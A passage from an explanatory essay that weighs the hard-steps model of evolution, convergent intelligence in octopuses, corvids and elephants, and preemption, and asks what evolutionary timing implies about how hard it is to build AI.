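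They considered such limits unreasonably low. The origin of life, for instance, may have needed a particular combination of molecules that almost never forms by chance. This possibility is a fair reason to allow for very long waits, but it doesn't show that the waits were long. The timing supports Mayr's view that high intelligence is improbable on a given planet, but figures such as one in a trillion mostly reflect how little anyone knows about the transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that under SIA the result reverses and intelligence becomes common.

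### Hard steps or a slow planet

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly, partly because he could think of no reason why humans would have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposed one. For most of its history, Earth was unfit for humans and for some of their necessary ancestors. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.45 billion years ago, and the level became high enough for humans only in the last 800 million years or so. In their alternative model, there are no hard steps, and each transition happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

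Mills and colleagues took the five most popular candidates for hard steps (life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*) and found that the gaps between them averaged 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest. Carter's model predicts roughly even spacing like this. Mills and colleagues did not claim to have refuted Carter, but they argued that some of these events may look unique only because later competition or extinction has hidden other attempts. That possibility has to be judged on evidence other than timing.

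Earth's slowly changing environment explains why humans came late, but intelligence could still be rare. If a typical planet needs 50 billion years to build up enough oxygen, observers will evolve only on the exceptional planets that did it within the time available. This selection effect can make unlikely geology look typical to those observers, just as it can with unlikely biology. Under the model of Mills and colleagues, intelligence is common only if Earth's environment changed at a typical speed, which we can't determine from Earth alone.

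Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already included such a delay. In their model, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen had risen, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made fast transitions considerably more probable, but they still found a probability of over 60 per cent that a planet has less than a one in a trillion chance of producing intelligence. That figure again depends on their very wide prior.

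Watson accepted that the environment had caused long delays but still assumed hard steps. He estimated a delay of about half a billion years between the first oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, and at least another billion between the first complex cells and the changes that made large animals possible. No further hard step could happen during these delays. If they total D and the habitable lifetime is T, the hard steps and the time left after the last one must fit into T − D. With n hard steps, the expected date of the last one is then (nT + D)/(n + 1).

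With 5.7 billion years of habitability and a delay of 1.5 billion, the expected date is 4.3 billion years with two hard steps and 4.65 billion with three. Humans appeared between those dates, so the best estimate falls from four steps to two or three. This result depends on the size of the delay, which is uncertain. By the same formula, a total delay of about 3.4 billion years would reduce the estimate to one hard step.

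Telescopes may help to decide between the two views. Watson regards oxygen-releasing photosynthesis as a good candidate for a hard step, because it evolved only once. If it was a hard step, microbes may be common on other planets, but astronomers will almost certainly not find a planet with both life and an oxygen-rich atmosphere. If there are no hard steps, most planets that have life and stay habitable long enough should develop such an atmosphere. Oxygen can also build up without life, so the best evidence would be oxygen together with methane, because the two gases react with each other and something has to keep replacing them. In 1993 Sagan and colleagues reported that the Galileo spacecraft had detected this combination on Earth.

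Finding the two gases together on several planets would be strong evidence that photosynthesis is not a hard step. But it would reveal little about how likely intelligence is to evolve, since any of the later transitions could still be extremely unlikely.

### Which steps were hard

The formulas do not identify the steps, so researchers need other reasons to think that a transition was difficult. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) suggests two difficult transitions, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes specify the molecules that read genes. Similarly, people need shared rules to understand a language, which they pass on largely through language. The code, its interpreter and the feedback that keeps them matched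 must therefore develop together.

Prokopenko and colleagues used game theory to argue that this may leave only a narrow path. If few others share a convention, following it brings little benefit, and small errors can push a population away from it. They offered this as a conjecture and did not estimate how often evolution would succeed. They noted that their proposal resembles Carter's original one. Carter's two examples of possible hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

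The timing fits the proposal only moderately well. If there were exactly two hard steps, we would expect the first about a third of the way through the habitable lifetime, but life seems to have appeared within the first tenth. If we use Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' dates and assume the code was in place by then, the chance of the first of two steps coming that early is about 15 per cent, which is low but not low enough to reject the proposal.

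### What the timing means for AI

For the feasibility of AI, the number of hard steps in evolution matters less than where they occurred. Hard steps that came before nervous systems, such as photosynthesis or the genetic code, would be no obstacle to engineers. Even a hard step in the origin of language might not be much of an obstacle, since AI systems can learn from human writing. An unlikely improvement in the design of brains would be a greater concern.

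Shulman and Bostrom used the timing to limit where such an improvement could be. They inferred with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. This holds in the simple model. If there were three hard steps and the third has just finished, the other two could have happened at any time in the previous 4.6 billion years, and the chance that either fell within the last 6 million is about 0.3 per cent.

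Those 6 million years could still include one hard step, because the present is not a randomly chosen moment. If the last hard step was the one that made people able to study their own origins, it will always look recent to them. Carter's "final breakthrough" may have been a step of this kind, and Watson counts the emergence of humans as one, as do all eight published lists that Mills and colleagues compared. In his slides, Shulman also left open the possibility that going from the intelligence of a chimpanzee or a crow to that of a human is a hard step.

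"At most one hard step" limits how many steps were hard, but not how hard that one step could be. Carter pointed out that a single step would be enough to make our civilization the only one in the galaxy if it took, on average, more than 10^10 times the available time.

The timing also does not show that the emergence of humans was a hard step. Watson includes it because a technological species could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. This is some evidence that such species do not evolve quickly once complex animals exist. But an average wait of one billion years would explain the delay just as well as an average wait of a trillion, and one billion years is too short for a hard step.

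The limit of one recent step also depends on evolution never losing a step it has made. Shulman and Bostrom considered whether catastrophes could undo earlier steps, and thought that at plausible rates this would make little difference. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall later modelled it in detail in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) and found that it could make a large difference. If a catastrophe can undo a step, the planets that succeed are mostly those where the next step came before the catastrophe did. When catastrophes are frequent, several hard steps can fall close together. If complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, the gaps between steps also get shorter towards the present.

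It is not clear whether this applies to human ancestors. Two hard steps would fit into 6 million years only if something threatened to undo the first within a few million years. Extinction could do that if only one species had the new trait. Mayr thought an average species lasts about 100,000 years, so more than one hard step in the human line is at least possible.

Timing can also fail to show that intelligence depended on a lucky early design. Shulman and Bostrom gave the example of planets where nervous systems evolve quickly, but most of the possible designs can never develop into anything like a human brain. Animals with whichever design comes first fill the available niches and keep out the others. Almost every such planet reaches a dead end. The few that start with a good design produce intelligence at an ordinary pace, so the dates in their history don't reveal how lucky they were.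 Engineers could also choose a design that leads nowhere, but they can more easily abandon it and try another.

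## Whether intelligence evolved once or many times

People were bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but they might not have found similar abilities in other lineages. If memory, flexible learning and tool use were extremely hard to evolve, most observers would live on planets where only their own ancestors had evolved them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore thought that convergent evolution could show, even under SSA, that some of the steps towards human intelligence were fairly easy.

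Their main examples were octopuses, corvids (the family of crows and ravens) and elephants. It matters how long ago each last shared an ancestor with humans, because anything both lineages inherited from that ancestor may have evolved only once.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Mussini (2023) reports in *Children of time* that at least one species assembles shelters and carries them around for later use.

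Corvids and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, learn tool use from each other and deceive rivals to protect their food stores. The elephant lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have a sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cited a review that ranked elephants with the great apes.

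These animals show that evolution several times turned the few simple nerves of the same worm-like ancestor into a brain that can solve new problems. Without them, we might reasonably suspect that this step was the improbable part of human evolution.

### Birds and mammals

The corvid example is much weaker if birds and mammals inherited the circuits behind their intelligence from the same ancestor. Mammals reason with the neocortex, an outer sheet of the brain with six layers of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and for the first half of the twentieth century anatomists assumed that birds acted mostly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles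 compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have, so he concluded that they had evolved separately.

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes three studies on this dispute, published in *Science* in February 2025. Two of them used single-cell RNA sequencing, which identifies cell types by their active genes. Fernando García-Moreno's team in Spain tracked cells in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos, recording when each type of neuron formed and where it ended up. The finished circuits looked very similar but had formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the brain.

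Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, made an atlas of the cells in the chicken pallium and compared it with those of mice and lizards. They found similar circuits made of different neurons. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, birds have kept most of the inhibitory (signal-damping) neurons that other vertebrates have, but their excitatory (signal-passing) neurons evolved in their own way.

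In the third study, Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck used deep learning to compare DNA and found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches that influence how the neocortex or the ridge develops. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, using some of the same inherited parts. Specialists still disagree about whether this evidence better supports Karten's view or Puelles's.

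None of the three studies tested what the circuits can do, and chickens are not considered especially intelligent. The abilities of crows and parrots came later, when their brains became much larger relative to their bodies. Mussini notes that this happened separately in the two groups, in parrots because their bodies shrank and in corvids because their brains grew faster than their bodies.

### Clever animals without radio telescopes

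Lineweaver dismissed the general trend towards bigger brains as an artefact of looking back from humans, but he accepted that birds and dolphins are exceptions. On a scale where the average living mammal scores 1, the relative brain size of the last common ancestor of birds and humans was below 0.1. Birds now score about 0.8 and humans about 8. However, he denied that these increases were independent. Animals that evolved eyes separately, for example, shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion of the 4 billion years since life began, and inherited from them the same light-sensitive proteins and the same genes for building bodies. Lineweaver compared these genes to toggle switches. It is not very surprising if two lineages with the same few switches both sometimes flip the one for a bigger brain.

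This is a good reason not to expect clever animals on a planet where life began separately. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that clever animals evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist, because that claim assumes the switches are present.

Lineweaver also pointed out that if human-like intelligence were useful enough to evolve repeatedly, we should be able to name creatures that evolved it on separate continents, and we can't. Isolated places did produce clever animals. South America was an island for most of the 36 million or more years since its monkeys split from those of the Old World. Its capuchins evolved large brains independently, and they walk on two legs to carry stones, which they use as tools. In New Zealand, the kea, a parrot, can disarm baited traps with a stick. But neither place produced a civilization before people arrived.

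Lineweaver added that octopuses have evolved separately for 600 million years, and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, without building a radio telescope. He conceded that an animal living underwater without hands may be unable to build one, or uninterested in doing so.

Mussini replied that although the octopus lineage is ancient, its intelligence evolved more recently. The nautilus, which probably resembles the earliest members of the group, has a simple ring-shaped brain. The vampire squid, which branched off early from the octopus line, has a fairly small, smooth one. The folded brains of some coastal octopuses seem to have evolved much later, and probably more than once.

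Mussini counted at least eight separate origins of social, tool-using intelligence: in octopuses and their relatives, parrots, corvids, elephants, whales, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. All eight date from roughly the last 100 million years, although animals have existed for more than 500 million. For most of animal history, no lineage could soon have evolved high intelligence, so its absence then is little evidence of what clever animals can evolve into.

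Mussini explains this late cluster by random drift in brain size and growth in the number of species, without requiring selection to favour intelligence in general. Brain sizes can't fall below zero but have no fixed upper limit, so if they drift up and down at random, the largest brains get larger over time even while most lineages stay much the same. Drift alone seems too slow to match the fossils, but if the number of species has also grown exponentially, there have been more and more chances for an unusually large brain to appear. This is consistent with Lineweaver's observation that most lineages show no trend. The explanation depends on this exponential growth, though, and some palaeontologists think the growth levelled off and only looks exponential because fossils are sampled unevenly.

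Mussini concluded that the step from simple animals to high intelligence is probably not a bottleneck. Human ancestors went from ape-like abilities to civilization in less than 10 million years, which he thought too quick for a very improbable step. This argument is weak, because an extremely hard step can also look quick on the few planets where it succeeds. His argument from how early humans appeared is better. He estimated that clever social animals could exist on Earth for about 1,300 million years, and humans arrived within the first 100 million. If the step from such animals to humans were extremely hard, it would be about equally likely to happen at any time in that period, so the chance of it happening this early would be only 8 per cent.

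The other seven lineages have not had enough time to show how long a clever lineage usually takes to reach high intelligence. Suppose each has been clever for 20 million years, for a total of 140 million. If a clever lineage took 20 million years on average to reach high intelligence, the chance that all seven would still have failed would be less than one in a thousand. If it took 500 million years, the chance would be 76 per cent, and if it took a trillion years, almost 100 per cent. Their failure is therefore evidence only against a very short average time.

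### What animal brains may conceal

Clever behaviour doesn't prove that an animal's brain could develop into anything like a human one. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with chess programs, which beat people but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. If the brains of crows or octopuses work in a way that can't be scaled up, we can infer little about human intelligence or AI from how easily they evolved.

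Earth's intelligent animals may also all have benefited from the same lucky events in their shared ancestry. All of them have neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom believed had evolved only once and could therefore have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Artificial neural networks work well with units far simpler than living neurons, which is a reason to doubt that engineers would need to repeat that luck. Some obscure feature of the animals' worm-like ancestor could also have made large brains possible in all its descendants, just as all eyes use some of the same inherited proteins and control genes.

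Shulman concluded that the animal evidence leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor, reaching it from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus may be a hard step, or the ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. A hard step between the first simple brains and those of crows or elephants is unlikely on this evidence, unless it depended on something these animals all inherited.

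In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, Dornhaus (2026) argues for a version of the second possibility. Learning, tool use and problem-solving are common among animals, but natural selection for individual reproduction does not seem enough to explain the human brain. Dornhaus suggests that the brain grew because it impressed potential mates, like a peacock's tail, and that such exaggerated intelligence may be a rare accident. That would fit Mayr's suggestion that natural selection does not favour high intelligence. That lack of selection would be little obstacle to engineers.

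### Whether being alone means that intelligence is hard

Mills and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that other events were unique, and either could also explain why humans are alone. Extinction may have hidden other cases, or the first lineage to gain the trait may have prevented others from gaining it (preemption).

Whole lineages can disappear without trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic bodies from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of plants. They then recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If those three had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would know about them. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that this vulnerability is common.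 Among the groups he studied that had a fossil record and had independently evolved an innovation also found in other groups, between half and three-quarters contained five species or fewer.

This explanation works better for ancient microbes than for high intelligence. Mills and colleagues pointed out that an industrial civilization from the distant past might leave little recognisable evidence, but its builders would presumably have had large brains, and skulls fossilise. Mussini looked for promising candidates among extinct animals and found none outside the ancestors and close relatives of today's clever lineages. Even troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest brains for their size, only matched ostriches and chickens.

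The most plausible cases of intelligence that evolved and then died out are other hominins. Neanderthals separated from our ancestors more than 430,000 years ago. They had brains as large as ours, used fire, made tools from several parts and wore ornaments. Nobody knows whether they could have founded a civilization. Even if they could have, they would not be a fully independent case, because they inherited much of their intelligence from an ancestor they shared with us. Their example would show only that the last stage in the evolution of intelligence was not very hard.

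Neanderthals may also be an example of preemption, although researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a species with advanced technology would normally occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and stop others from evolving into it. Most civilizations would then find themselves alone even if intelligence evolved easily. But preemption can't explain why South America, Australia and Madagascar produced no civilization during the tens of millions of years before people reached them.

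A simple model shows how much depends on preemption. Suppose, purely for illustration, that successes on a planet are independent and that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events, with an average of λ per planet. Among planets with at least one success, the share with exactly one is λe^(−λ)/(1 − e^(−λ)), which simplifies to λ/(e^λ − 1).

As in the earlier example with 50 billion species, this probability is almost 1 when λ is tiny, 0.58 when λ is 1 and about 0.0005 when λ is 10. If someone starts out thinking that λ is equally likely to be 10, 1 or one in a million, and then finds a single success, they should give those values probabilities of about 0.03, 37 and 63 per cent. Replacing one in a million with one in a trillion would not change these figures.

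If the first success always prevents others, however, every civilization will find exactly one success, whatever λ would otherwise have been. Even a one in ten chance that preemption is universal raises the chance of finding exactly one success when λ is 10 from 0.0005 to about 0.1. The evidence against very easy intelligence weakens from about 2,000:1 to about 10:1.

Even if the first civilization preempts later ones, we can still observe when it arose. If clever animals would produce an average of ten civilizations over Mussini's 1,300 million years without preemption, the chance of the first arriving within 100 million years would be about 54 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if success were extremely rare. On those dates, the early arrival of humans favours the easier case by about 7 to 1. That ratio will be smaller if Earth stops supporting large animals much sooner than Mussini expects.
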